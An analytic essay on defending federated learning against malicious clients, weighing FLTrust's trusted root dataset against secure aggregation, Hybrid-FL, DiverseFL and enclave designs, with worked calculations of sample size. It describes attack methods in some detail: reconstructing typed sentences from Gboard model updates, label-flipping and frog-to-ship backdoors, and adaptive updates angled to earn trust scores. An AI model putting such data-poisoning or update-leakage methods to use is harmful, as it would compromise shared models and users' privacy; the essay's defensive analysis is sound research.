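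Suliman and Leith demonstrate this with the sentence "learning online is not so private". After one training step, the biases of those six words had moved in one direction and those of all other words in the opposite direction.

To recover the order of the words, the attacker starts with one recovered word, adds whichever word on the recovered list the updated model rates most probable next, and repeats this until the sentence is complete. Doing this with each word as the opening produces too many sentences, so the attacker keeps only those that the update made much more probable, because the user most likely typed them.

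They tested the attack on sets of 16 to 256 short sentences from a public collection of text messages. The number of sentences and the length of training made little difference to word recovery, but longer training improved sentence recovery. Adding random noise on the phone gave little protection unless there was enough to make the model useless. The attack recovers only words in the model's vocabulary, so unusual names and slang stay hidden, and it needs an individual user's update. The tests used Google's own model, but the updates were simulated.

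Text is an easy target because the model's output is the user's input shifted by one word, but images leak too. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed training images from the models that clients sent to a server running FLTrust. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, 2024), a survey of such attacks, concludes that keeping data local fails to protect privacy in a wide variety of settings.

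If the server can read typed messages out of individual updates, the objection to a root dataset is weaker, because a hundred examples that people knowingly handed over add little to what the server could already learn. But the leak is a better reason to hide the updates than to collect more data, and FLTrust and GShield both require access to them. GShield inspects the same layer that Suliman and Leith used.

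### Consent for a narrow purpose

Supporters of an opt-in sample can also question whether the rule is as fixed as Mouri and colleagues suggest. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, proposed a new definition of the field. A later Google paper, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), says this definition is based on privacy principles rather than on a particular division of work between devices and server. The four principles it lists are data minimisation, anonymisation, transparency and control, and the ability of others to verify and audit the system.

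A small opt-in sample could satisfy at least two of these. A hundred examples used only for scoring is about as little data as any server could collect, and asking first gives people control. Verification is harder because users have to take the operator's word that it uses the examples only for scoring, and the strict rule is attractive because it avoids that need for trust. Still, this use breaks no promise to someone who understands the purpose and agrees to it. The strict rule is right about people who were never asked. Whether data-protection law would accept the consent of people who were asked is a separate question.

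The volunteers can't consent for anyone else. For their hundred examples to be useful, the server has to read the individual updates of every client in the round, and most of those clients did not agree to this.

### Scoring and secure aggregation

The protocol Google announced in 2017 is a form of secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Clients can do this by masking their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. In the worked example of FLTrust with three clients, the first entries of the updates were 4 for A, −30 for B and 10 for C. Suppose A and B agree on the secret number 100, A and C on 20, and B and C on 50. In each pair, the first client adds the number and the second subtracts it. A sends 4 + 100 + 20 = 124, B sends −30 − 100 + 50 = −80, and C sends 10 − 20 − 50 = −60. The total is −16, the same as without the secret numbers, but the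 server can't tell from any single message what its sender computed.

Secure aggregation also hides that B is the attacker. *CQSA* (2026) notes that it limits a server's ability to detect malicious clients for this reason. A server running FLTrust can't work out any client's cosine from the total.

This conflict is a practical one for Gboard. Suliman and Leith wrote in 2022 that the app did not yet use secure aggregation, but *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* describes a system that does. To run FLTrust unmodified, Google would have to give up secure aggregation, which protects every participating user, to use a sample from a few.

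Secure aggregation also has weaknesses. Suliman and Leith point out that a dishonest operator who also controls the system for verifying clients' identities could surround a real client with fake ones, then subtract the fake clients' updates from the total to recover the real client's update. A server can also bypass some protocols by sending different models to different clients. *Armadillo* (2025) counters this by having each client submit a digital fingerprint of the model it received, so that the protocol can exclude any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

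Some checks work even when updates are hidden. *Armadillo* favours a limit on each update's length, and cites experiments in which such limits stopped many severe attacks. A limit of 5 would prevent client B from sending (−30, −40) but not (−3, −4), which has length 5 and still points exactly the wrong way.

Several groups have tried to keep the scoring while encrypting the updates. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, compute FLTrust's scores while keeping clients' data private from the server and from one another. FLTrust sets negative cosines to zero, and they replace that step with a polynomial, which requires only addition and multiplication. No polynomial is zero for every negative cosine and positive for the rest, so the replacement is inexact, and some clients that FLTrust would exclude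 keep a small weight.

Nie and colleagues have each client prove that its model is close enough to the server's reference model. The client uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Clients hide their models by adding a random mask, but they all add the same mask, so subtracting one masked model from another cancels the mask and reveals how the two models differ. The privacy therefore looks weaker than the paper claims. The server also sends the reference model to every client for use in the proof. If volunteers supplied the root dataset, their examples might leak through it to other users, in the same way that clients' data leak to the server.

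*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and nobody can decrypt a result unless all the servers cooperate. Each client multiplies its update by a number that no server knows, then encrypts it. The servers multiply the encrypted update by the reference update, entry by entry, and jointly decrypt the products. Their sum is proportional to the client's trust score. The servers then compute the weighted average under encryption.

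There seems to be a gap here too. The servers know the reference update, so they can divide it out of the decrypted products and obtain the client's update multiplied by r. Multiplying by r hides the update's length but not the signs of its entries, which Suliman and Leith's attack relies on. Kasyap and colleagues add a random offset to the products, but it has to be small enough not to change their order, so it may not hide much.

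The overhead is more encouraging. With 100 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters, encrypted FLTrust needed 0.263 gigabytes of communication, while encrypted Krum needed 13. FLTrust's overhead rises in proportion to the number of clients because it compares each client with a single reference, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly with up to 40% of the clients malicious. But the tests used no more than 200 clients, and the largest model had 818,000 parameters. Gboard's table of word representations alone has about 912,000 (96 numbers for each of 9,502 words).

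## Proposals in which consenting clients share part of their data

Some researchers propose a compromise between collecting a separate root dataset and keeping all user data off the server. Clients who consent send the server a small part of the data already on their devices. Zhang and colleagues point out that in practice a root dataset has a different distribution from the devices' own data. Examples from the devices should match that data more closely, so supporters expect a small number of them to work better than no data or made-up examples.

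### Hybrid-FL

*Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a few clients upload their data and the server train on it, to recover the accuracy that models lose when clients' data are non-IID. An earlier remedy gave every client the same small set of shared data. Yoshida and colleagues object that suitable public data may not exist and that people may refuse to install unknown data on their devices.

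They assume that fewer than 1% of clients will agree to share data in return for money or a free subscription. The figure is a guess, which they keep low because if the incentive persuaded many clients, the server could train an accurate model on the uploads alone, without federated learning.

The simulation has 1,000 clients around one mobile-phone mast. In each round the server asks 100 of them, chosen at random, how many examples of each class they hold, how fast their connection and processor are, and whether they allow their data to be uploaded. It picks some clients to train and some of those that allow uploads to send their data. The uploads happen while the other clients are training, so they don't lengthen the round. The server then trains the model on the uploaded data and averages the result with the clients' models.

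To balance the uploads, the server takes one example of each class in turn and repeats the cycle until time runs out. Each example comes from the volunteer with the fastest connection who still has an example of that class. If the volunteers hold 900 pictures of cats and 100 of ships, and there is time for 200 uploads, the server ends up with 100 of each.

In the main test, ten clients (1% of the total) allowed uploads, and most clients had pictures from only about two of the ten classes. Hybrid-FL's accuracy was 13.5% higher on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% higher on Fashion-MNIST than that of FedCS, an earlier protocol without uploads. The volunteers gave far more than a hundred examples, since each client held between 100 and 1,000 pictures and ten clients would have had about 5,500 on average.

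The uploads don't account for all of Hybrid-FL's improvement, because it also changed how the server chooses the clients that train, favouring those whose data even out the classes. A second test on CIFAR-10, in which clients typically had four classes, partly separates the effects of the two changes.

| Uploads | Accuracy with FedCS's rule for choosing trainers | Accuracy with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
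| None | 70.7% | not tested |
| From the fastest volunteers | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Balanced by class | 72.1% | 75.0% |

Uploads alone added 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, and the new rule added another 2.5 to 2.9. Some of that second gain may be due to uploads, since the new rule left time for about 10% more of them.

Balancing the classes made almost no difference. Yoshida and colleagues think this is because they assigned connection speeds at random, so choosing the fastest volunteers was equivalent to choosing at random. They also chose the ten volunteers at random from the 1,000 clients. Real volunteers choose themselves, and the balancing rule can correct only for the classes they hold, not for other ways they are unusual.

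Hybrid-FL doesn't defend against attackers. The server accepts clients' reports of what data they hold without checking them and trains directly on whatever they upload, so a malicious volunteer could poison the model without sending a model update. An operator could use the same uploads as a root dataset, but the Hybrid-FL experiments don't test this.

Later designs also combine training on the server with training on the clients, but get the server's data in other ways. In *A Hybrid Architecture for Federated and Centralized Learning* (2021), clients whose devices are too weak to train send their datasets to the server. This improved accuracy by up to 20% over federated learning when only half the clients could train, presumably because the other half's data would otherwise go unused. *Mixed Federated Learning* (2022) merges updates from the clients with updates from a data centre, whose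 data may be quite different from the clients' data. *Accelerating Hybrid Federated Learning Convergence under Partial Participation* (2023) assumes that the operator already has a small dataset that roughly resembles the whole population's data. All three designs are meant to improve or speed up training rather than detect attackers.

### DiverseFL

Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution*, do use clients' data to check updates. In their design, DiverseFL, every client sends a random 1 to 3% of its data to the server once, before training starts. The data go into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of the server whose contents the operator can't read. In each round, the enclave trains on each client's sample separately and so computes a separate reference update, rᵢ, for every client i. The server accepts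 the client's own update, gᵢ, only if it passes two tests:

gᵢ · rᵢ > 0

0.5 < ‖gᵢ‖ / ‖rᵢ‖ < 2

The first test requires the client's update and its reference to be less than 90 degrees apart. The second requires the client's update to be between half and twice as long as its reference. The server averages the updates that pass both tests with equal weight and drops the rest for that round.

In the worked example of FLTrust, client C sent the update (10, 0) and got a trust score of only 0.6, because the shared reference was (3, 4). Suppose C is honest but has unusual data, and C's own sample gives the reference (8, 1). The inner product is then 80 and the ratio of the lengths is about 1.2, so C's update passes both tests and counts in full. An update of (−10, 0) would fail the first test, on the inner product, and (100, 0) would fail the second, on the ratio of the lengths.

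The experiments had 23 clients, five of which misbehaved. Prakash and colleagues sorted the training data by class before dividing it, so each client had examples from only one or two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10, each client held about 2,200 images, so a 1% sample was about 22 images. With samples of that size, DiverseFL's accuracy was close to that of an ideal filter given the identities of the misbehaving clients, and with 3% samples it was slightly higher.

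The direction test did the most to separate honest clients from misbehaving ones. In a 1,000-round run on MNIST, the misbehaving clients trained on wrong labels. The ten honest clients that the paper plots passed the direction test in every round. Of the three misbehaving clients, two passed it in one round each and the third passed it in three.

DiverseFL clearly outperformed FLTrust in these experiments, even though FLTrust had a root dataset drawn at random from all the training data. Because that dataset covers every class, an honest client with only pictures of trucks will send an update that points well away from FLTrust's reference update, and FLTrust will give it little or no weight. DiverseFL compares the client's update with one computed from the truck pictures that client shared. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) than on MNIST. Prakash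 and colleagues attribute this to more complex data and larger networks, both of which make updates vary more.

FLTrust also failed to stop a backdoor that made the model label frogs as ships. About half the images that the malicious clients trained on were ordinary, so some of their updates pointed partly in the same direction as the server's reference update. DiverseFL stopped the backdoor because those updates didn't match the ones computed from the clients' own samples.

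Giving each client only one or two classes is an extreme split, and it suits a method that has a separate reference for each client. FLTrust would presumably do better when clients' data overlap more, as the data did in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

DiverseFL comes with a convergence theorem too, adapted from FLTrust's, but it turns out to be empty. The theorem bounds the distance between the current model and the best one, and in each round the bound multiplies that distance by a factor of at least

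√(1 − x²/4) + 1.5x

where x is the ratio of the smallest curvature assumed for the loss to the largest, and lies between 0 and 1. (The 1.5 follows from the upper threshold of 2.) The factor would have to be below 1 to show that training converges. It is above 1 for every possible x, and already about 1.15 at x = 0.1. The case for DiverseFL therefore depends on its experiments.

### What the enclave protects

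Before a client sends its sample, it can ask the enclave's hardware to prove which program is running inside. If it is the published program, which uses the samples only to compute references, the client encrypts its sample with a key shared only with the enclave. This largely removes the need for users to take the operator's word for what happens to their examples.

The operator still controls everything outside the enclave. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that this leaves in enclave-based federated learning. The operator can withhold or alter the enclave's inputs, and can return the enclave to an earlier state. In one of the paper's simulations, a dishonest operator kept resetting the enclave and repeating the selection of clients until it left out everyone with pictures of trucks, and the model became poor at recognising trucks. An operator can also run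 the averaging twice, once with a particular client and once without, and learn that client's update from the difference.

The second attack matters for DiverseFL because its 2022 revision moves the averaging into the enclave to keep the updates private. To prevent both attacks, Wu and colleagues propose that several servers, each with an enclave, keep a shared record that nobody can revert to an earlier version. They tested this with up to 3,400 clients. Prakash and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they acknowledge that flaws or hidden circuits in the chip could expose the samples.

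An enclave can also serve only a limited number of clients. The one in the experiments had 128 megabytes of protected memory and computed the references one after another. To avoid delaying the round, it had to finish them all in the time one client took to train and send its update. With 3% samples it could serve between 38 and 105 clients, depending on the model and the data. With 1% samples and the simplest model it could serve several hundred. The clients were slow Raspberry Pi 3 computers, and faster devices would leave the enclave less time. But newer enclaves have far more memory, and an operator can add more enclaves because each client's reference is independent of the others.

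FLTrust needs only a few volunteers, but DiverseFL needs a sample from every client because it has no reference for checking a client that hasn't shared one. Getting everyone's consent is harder with more clients. For a keyboard with a million users, 22 examples each would add up to 22 million, and anyone who refused would have to stay out of training or go unchecked. DiverseFL fits a group of hospitals much better, which is the example Prakash and colleagues give.

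### When clients supply the standard for their own updates

DiverseFL checks each client's update against data that the client itself supplied, which is a serious weakness against a deliberate attacker. A malicious client could label every frog in its sample as a ship and then train on data with the same wrong labels. Its update would agree with its reference, pass both tests and count in full. The frogs-to-ships experiment doesn't cover this case, because the samples in that experiment revealed the attack.

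The 2022 revision avoids the problem by assuming that clients are honest but may develop faults, such as software errors. The design suits this case because a client that develops a fault after sharing a sound sample will no longer match that sample.

The first version addressed malicious clients by suggesting that experts inspect the samples before training. For example, if the US National Institutes of Health were coordinating a group of cancer hospitals, its specialists could look for corrupted cases. But they would then see data that the enclave is supposed to hide from everyone. The paper also suggests using a small trained model to check the labels inside the enclave. This keeps the samples hidden but catches only the problems that the model can recognise.

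*CELEST* (2022), a system for detecting cyberattacks, requires clients to share much less data. Each participating client keeps a small trusted dataset on its own device, tests every new version of the shared model on it, and sends it to the server only if the model suddenly gets worse. The server then uses the dataset to look for the client that caused the damage, removes that client and undoes its updates. Different clients' datasets may reveal different attacks. However, the server again has to trust the data it receives, since an attacker could send rigged examples to get an honest client removed.

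### Whether real examples beat invented ones

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that invented data can be enough. It mentions test clients and beta users as possible sources of server data, but its experiments used neither. For a handwriting recognition model, the server data was 900 letters and digits generated in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, it was 900 photographs from another collection that lacked CIFAR-10's frog class. Training on either set alone gave an accuracy of only about 22%.

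In each round, their server discards the half of the updates that look least likely to reduce the model's error on these 900 examples. It combines the rest by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Then it briefly trains the new model on the 900 examples. With 60% of the clients malicious and very uneven client data, this method reached 77% accuracy on handwriting. Without the training step, no version exceeded 15%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 12% to 45%.

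These results weaken the claim that the server needs real user data, but they don't show that invented data can replace a root dataset in FLTrust, which uses the sample only for scoring. With 30% of the clients malicious, accuracy was 81% with no filter and 67% when Mai and colleagues used the computer-font letters only to filter updates. They attribute such losses to the filter removing honest clients. Adding the training step raised accuracy to 83%. They didn't run the direct comparison, with 900 genuine examples from users, and they tested only attackers that reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels.

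### Open recruitment or a clean sample

A sample of real data is most useful when it comes from many people, but each additional contributor raises the chance of including an attacker. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server draws ten volunteers at random, the chance that all ten are honest is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Malicious share of clients | 10 volunteers | 30 volunteers | 100 volunteers |
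|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Even this is optimistic, because attackers have a reason to volunteer and most other people don't. Suppose an operator invites users at random, 1% of them are malicious, and every malicious user accepts. If 5% of the honest users also accept, about 17% of the volunteers will be malicious. If only 1% of the honest users accept, which is about what Yoshida and colleagues assume, about half of the volunteers will be malicious. An open call would be worse, because fake accounts could volunteer too.

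A few bad contributors to a root dataset may do little harm early in training but much more later. Suppose a fifth of the examples are poisoned, and each pulls the reference update at right angles to the honest direction, as strongly as a clean example pulls it the right way. The reference update then turns by only about 14 degrees. As the model learns, its errors on the clean examples shrink and they pull less, but a wrongly labelled example keeps pulling hard for as long as the model gives the correct answer. Once each poisoned example pulls five times as hard as a clean one, the reference update is off by about 51 degrees. An operator who tested the sample only early in training might therefore miss the problem.

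In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a root dataset could consist of examples collected with explicit consent and verified by hand. They would remove duplicates, outliers and suspicious examples, check the labels, and repeat the process periodically. Their default sample has 3,000 examples, which is thirty times FLTrust's standard 100 and would take much more work to check by hand, although they describe it as in line with FLTrust.

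Even careful manual checking may miss too much poisoned data. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that neither human inspection nor the automated methods then available could pick out clean data precisely enough for the defences that need it. The paper's own method relies on a model trained only on clean data making large errors on poisoned examples. It can confidently identify about 5% of a collection as clean, so an operator would have to collect around 2,000 examples to get 100 clean ones. Existing defences worked at least as well with the sifted examples as with randomly chosen clean ones, but a sample for scoring other people's updates may depend more on unusual examples, which this kind of method could easily miss.

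Relabelling is more reliable against some attacks. If paid annotators replace the labels on volunteers' photographs, a malicious volunteer gains nothing by sending wrong ones. But annotators can't remove a backdoor pattern they don't notice. Relabelling also hardly helps with next-word prediction, because an attacker can type any sentence they want the model to learn, and its labels will be correct.

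Each of these checks also changes who ends up in the sample. If most users type in English, an outlier filter may well remove the person who texts in Spanish, whose updates were already the most likely to score badly. Annotators will disagree most about unusual pictures, so an operator who keeps only the examples they agree on will lose those pictures. People with sensitive data are likely to drop out once they learn that strangers will read it. Requiring a verified identity or a long-standing account keeps out many fake volunteers but also excludes new users.

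## How many examples reliable scoring needs

Each check on the trusted sample takes more computation as the sample grows, so a hundred examples would be convenient. But the evidence that a hundred is enough comes mainly from one experiment on handwritten digits.

### FLTrust's size test

Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the unevenly split version of MNIST. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error rates under attack were close to those of FedAvg without an attack, and the scaling attack's backdoor almost never worked. Using more than 100 improved both results only slightly.

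The test was easy. The model was a small network with between 140,000 and 260,000 parameters, depending on how it handles image edges. There were only ten classes, so a random sample of 100 contains about ten examples of each and almost never misses a class. The examples were also a uniform random sample of the clients' own data. Cao and colleagues didn't vary the sample size on their other five datasets.

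In each round, the server takes one training step on a random batch of 32 of the 100 root examples (64 for CIFAR-10). Over 2,000 rounds with batches of 32, it uses each example about 640 times.

This may partly explain why larger samples helped so little. Taken alone, a batch of 32 from a random sample of 100 is exactly as noisy as one from a random sample of 500. The larger sample only keeps the same sampling errors from coming back round after round. A server could get a better reference update from the same 100 examples by using all of them in every round, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

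### Larger models and more classes

Later papers often reuse the number without testing it. *FL-PLAS* (2025), a study of backdoor defences, gave FLTrust 100 root examples in experiments that included CIFAR-100. If those examples were drawn uniformly at random, they would miss about 37 of the 100 classes. An operator drawing at random needs about 50 examples for a 95% chance of covering all of ten classes, and about 760 for a hundred classes. Choosing examples by class takes far fewer, provided the volunteers have examples of every class.

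The most informative test with a large model is in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, by Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026). They trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They split the data evenly among ten clients, six of which trained on wrong labels. Their method, Grad-BANT, also weights updates by their agreement with a trusted reference, but it penalises long updates and carries over part of each client's weight from earlier rounds.

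The last column of the table shows the best accuracy they got from training on the trusted images alone.

| Trusted images | Best accuracy | Accuracy after the last round | Trusted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 28.7% |
| 500 | 84.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 62.2% | 54.2% |
| 1,500 | 84.0% | 83.5% | 60.9% |
| 2,000 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 65.3% |

The best accuracy hardly depended on sample size, and 100 images were enough to get a model with millions of parameters to its peak. But with 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy had fallen by 16 to 22 percentage points by the last round. Shestakov and colleagues conclude that sample size mainly affects stability late in training, and that covering every class matters much more.

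I don't think these figures establish a threshold of 1,500. The run with 1,000 images ended worse than the run with 100, and accuracy in any single round is partly luck. An operator could also avoid the drop by keeping the best version of the model, but would need a separate set of trusted examples to identify it.

Other methods seem to need more data. Xiao and colleagues tried root datasets of 2,000 to 6,000 images and found that accuracy fell as the sample shrank, because the reference agreed less well with the true direction. (The dataset is CIFAR-100 in their text but CIFAR-10 in the caption.) Their method pulls every client's update towards the reference. With their settings, if an update is at right angles to the reference, half of the result comes from the reference. Any error in the reference therefore enters every client's update in the same form, and averaging can't remove it. FLTrust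 leaves the reference out of the average, so it should need less data.

*GuardFed* varied the server's data from 1% to 10% of the whole dataset. The 1% setting used only manually collected examples. Accuracy and a measure of fairness between groups both improved as the server's data grew. The fairness result is a reason to be careful with very small samples, because a random sample of 100 has about five examples from a group that makes up 5% of users.

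Regatti and colleagues found much the same pattern as Cao and colleagues on small image models. When three of eight clients trained on wrong labels, a very small clean sample was enough for ByGARS, and adding more helped up to a point. DiverseFL worked with about 22 images per client, but it needs them from every client. None of these tests involved training a language model, so the figure of 100 is still a guess for a phone keyboard.

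### What the convergence proof requires

FLTrust's convergence theorem appears to call for a far larger sample. It bounds the distance between the model after t rounds, w(t), and the best possible model, w*:

‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ × ‖w(0) − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

Here α is the step size and ρ is the rate of progress per round. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the first term fades as training goes on. The second term never fades, and it depends on the root dataset through

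Δ₁ = σ₁ × √(2 × (d × ln 6 + ln(3/δ)) / |D₀|)

where d is the number of parameters, |D₀| is the number of root examples and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The constant σ₁ is one unit of gradient noise. The gradient is the list of slopes of the model's error, one per parameter, and σ₁ measures roughly how much it varies between examples in any one direction. Quadrupling the sample halves Δ₁, and quadrupling the number of parameters doubles it.

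The model for the phone-sensor data was the smallest that Cao and colleagues trained. It has 561 inputs and 6 possible activities, which makes 561 × 6 + 6 = 3,372 parameters. Bringing Δ₁ down to one unit of noise, with a 5% chance of failure, takes

|D₀| = 2 × (3,372 × ln 6 + ln 60) ≈ 12,000 examples

The entire dataset has 10,299 examples. With the 100 examples that worked in practice, Δ₁ is about eleven units. The same calculation for the handwritten-digit network gives at least half a million examples, but MNIST has 60,000 training images.

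The requirement is so large because the proof requires the reference to be close to the true gradient in every direction at once, and the errors add up over all d parameters. A trust score needs far fewer examples, since it depends only on whether two updates point in roughly the same direction.

The theorem also has a more basic problem. The proof lets the combined update miss the true gradient by three times the reference's error plus twice the length of the true gradient. An update that points exactly backwards misses by twice the length, so the proof hasn't ruled it out. At the step size that the proof uses, this allowance gives

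1 − ρ = √(1 − x²/4) + x + 24αΔ₂

where x is the ratio of the smallest curvature assumed for the loss to the largest, and Δ₂ is another error term that depends on the root dataset. The first two terms add up to more than 1 for every x between 0 and 1 (about 1.10 at x = 0.1). So ρ is negative and the bound grows every round, even if the reference is perfect. A different step size doesn't help. DiverseFL's theorem has the same fault.

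The guarantee therefore can't explain why 100 examples work, and it can't support a larger number either.

### Why a hundred examples can work

The earlier model of an update as a shared direction plus noise works better once the noise depends on the sample size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) explains that if the server computes its reference from m independent random examples, the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/m. Let v be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of such measurements for vision, language and diffusion models, describes this ratio as essentially the gradient's noise-to-signal level.

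The squared length of the reference is then about 1 + v/m times that of the true gradient. Only the true gradient contributes to the agreement between them, so their expected cosine is about

1 / √(1 + v/m)

The table uses v = 1,000, which is an illustrative value and not a measurement.

| Root examples | Cosine with the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 77° |
| 100 | 0.30 | 72° |
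| 500 | 0.58 | 55° |

In a model with 100,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003, with any given direction. A reference that is 72 degrees off has a cosine of about 0.31, which is about a hundred times larger.

Clients' updates are noisy too. If a client also uses 100 examples, the expected cosine between its update and the reference is 0.30 × 0.30, or about 0.09. With batches of 32 on both sides, as in most of the FLTrust experiments, it is about 0.03, which is tiny but still ten times what a random direction would get.

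FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so only their ratios matter. Going from 100 to 500 root examples nearly doubles every honest client's score but doesn't change honest clients' weights relative to one another. The only gain is that random updates, which already had little weight, lose some of it. This fits the slight improvements that Cao and colleagues saw beyond 100 examples. The ratio v also doesn't depend on the clients' total amount of data, which would explain why FLTrust didn't need a larger sample when there were more clients.

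Shestakov and colleagues have a theorem that puts the requirement in similar terms. It covers neural networks, and the condition it places on the reference is

E² ≤ η₀ + η₁ × G²

where E is the length of the reference's error, G is the length of the true gradient, and η₁ must be less than 1. Without compression, the theorem can't promise to bring the average squared gradient below 2η₀/(1 − η₁). For a random sample, E² averages (v/m) × G². Meeting the condition with η₀ = 0 therefore takes more than v examples, or over 1,000 in the illustration. So even this theorem, which has no obvious gap, would ask for at least ten times as many examples as seem to work.

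### Where the calculation breaks down

The comparison with random directions overstates how well the defence works, because attackers don't send random directions. They could pool the data on their devices, get a good estimate of the true gradient, and send an update at 45 degrees to it. With 100 root examples, that update has an expected cosine of 0.71 × 0.30 with the reference, or about 0.21. An honest client with 100 examples gets only 0.09, because its update is noisier. If a fifth of the clients do this, they receive about 37% of the weight.

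Having honest clients train on more data in each round would help here, but adding root examples wouldn't, because they raise the scores of honest and malicious clients by the same factor. The attacker in the FLTrust paper's adaptive attack had even more information and did little damage, so v was probably well below 1,000 in those experiments.

Reliable scoring also needs more examples late in training. As the model approaches its best state, the true gradient shrinks, but the gradients of individual examples still differ. If the true gradient falls to a tenth of its length and the noise stays the same, v rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With 100 examples on each side, an honest client's expected cosine with the reference is then 0.001, which is smaller than the typical magnitude of the cosine for a random direction. This is a pessimistic case, because in practice the noise usually falls somewhat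 as well.

Regatti and colleagues describe the same problem in ByGARS, where the scores become random near the end of training. They reduce the step sizes over time so that late rounds barely change the reputation a client has already earned. FLTrust keeps no reputations between rounds. It also rescales every update to the length of the reference update, and late in training most of that length is noise.

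Random vectors should score close to zero by this calculation, but when four of the ten clients in Shestakov and colleagues' experiments sent them, FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 10%, the level of guessing. FLTrust reached only 76.7% there without an attack, compared with about 92% for plain averaging, so the setup may have suited it badly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that 100 examples will work with every large model.

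### Many examples from few people

The calculation assumes independent examples, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* notes that the 1/m rule strictly holds only under that assumption. Volunteers each supply several examples, which are not independent. Thirty messages from one user share a language, a circle of friends and a way of spelling, so the thirtieth adds much less information than the first.

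Survey statisticians handle this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent random examples that would be equally informative. If each person gives k examples, n is the total and r is the correlation between two examples from the same person, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 300 examples from ten volunteers and a correlation of 0.2 between examples from the same person, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 44. The table shows how it changes when the 300 examples come from more people.

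| Volunteers | Examples each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 44 |
| 30 | 10 | 107 |
| 100 | 3 | 214 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

At v = 1,000, the expected cosine with the true direction is 0.48 for 300 independent examples but only 0.21 for the 300 from ten people. Asking those ten people for more examples wouldn't help much, because their effective size can't exceed 10/0.2, or 50. To reach an effective size of 100, an operator needs more than 20 people. With 25 people, it would need 16 examples from each.

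The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It could be much lower for photographs of assigned objects and higher for typed text. The FLTrust experiments don't show the effect of this correlation, because Cao and colleagues drew their examples from the pooled data of all the clients, whereas a real sample of 100 examples might come from just three helpful employees.

Recruiting more people also makes it more likely that one of them is an attacker. If 1% of volunteers are malicious, around 30 people with ten examples each looks like a reasonable compromise. This gives an effective size of 107 and a 74% chance that everyone is honest.

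### Choosing a size with a pilot test

An operator doesn't have to guess v or the correlation. It can collect a pilot sample, say three examples from each of 100 volunteers, and split the volunteers at random into two halves. It then computes an update from each half, starting from the same partly trained model, and takes the cosine c between the two. With h examples in each half, the expected value of c is 1/(1 + v/h), so

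v ≈ h × (1/c − 1)

If h is 150 and c averages 0.13 over many random splits, v is about 1,000. The split has to be between people, not examples, so that the estimate includes the effect of correlated examples. The operator can then use it to predict what more volunteers would add if each also gave three examples. Repeating the measurement on models from early, middle and late training shows how quickly the reference gets worse.

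The next step is to try the scores on real clients. For some rounds, the server can keep its existing rule for training and log trust scores without using them. It scores every client twice, using two separate root samples of the same size. If different clients score low on the two samples, the samples are too small. This test doesn't require knowing which clients are malicious, but it does require access to individual updates, so an operator that uses secure aggregation can't run it. It also wouldn't reveal attackers that score highly on both samples.

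To find out how many examples it needs to withstand attacks, the operator has to stage them in a simulation. Some simulated clients can train on wrong labels while others send updates at 45 degrees to the honest average. The operator can then enlarge the root dataset until the results stop improving. Shestakov and colleagues' results suggest running each simulation to the last round, because the best accuracy during training would have hidden the problem.

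Measuring that accuracy can take more trusted data than the scoring does. With 100 held-out examples, an operator can measure an accuracy of 84% to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to notice a 16-point drop, but measuring to within 2 points takes about 1,300 examples.

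## How much skew in the sample the scoring tolerates

A larger root dataset makes the reference update less noisy, but it doesn't correct a sample with the wrong mix of data. A thousand messages from teenagers still pull the reference update towards the way teenagers type. Cao and colleagues tested one kind of skew, in which the sample contains too many examples of one class.

### FLTrust's bias test

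The bias probability is the share of the 100 root examples taken from one chosen class, with the rest drawn at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a value of 0.1 gives a balanced sample. At 0.4, the sample has 40 examples of one class and six or seven of each of the others. At 0.8, it has 80 of one class and about two of each of the others. The phone-sensor data have six classes and the tissue images eight, so their samples are balanced at 0.17 and 0.125.

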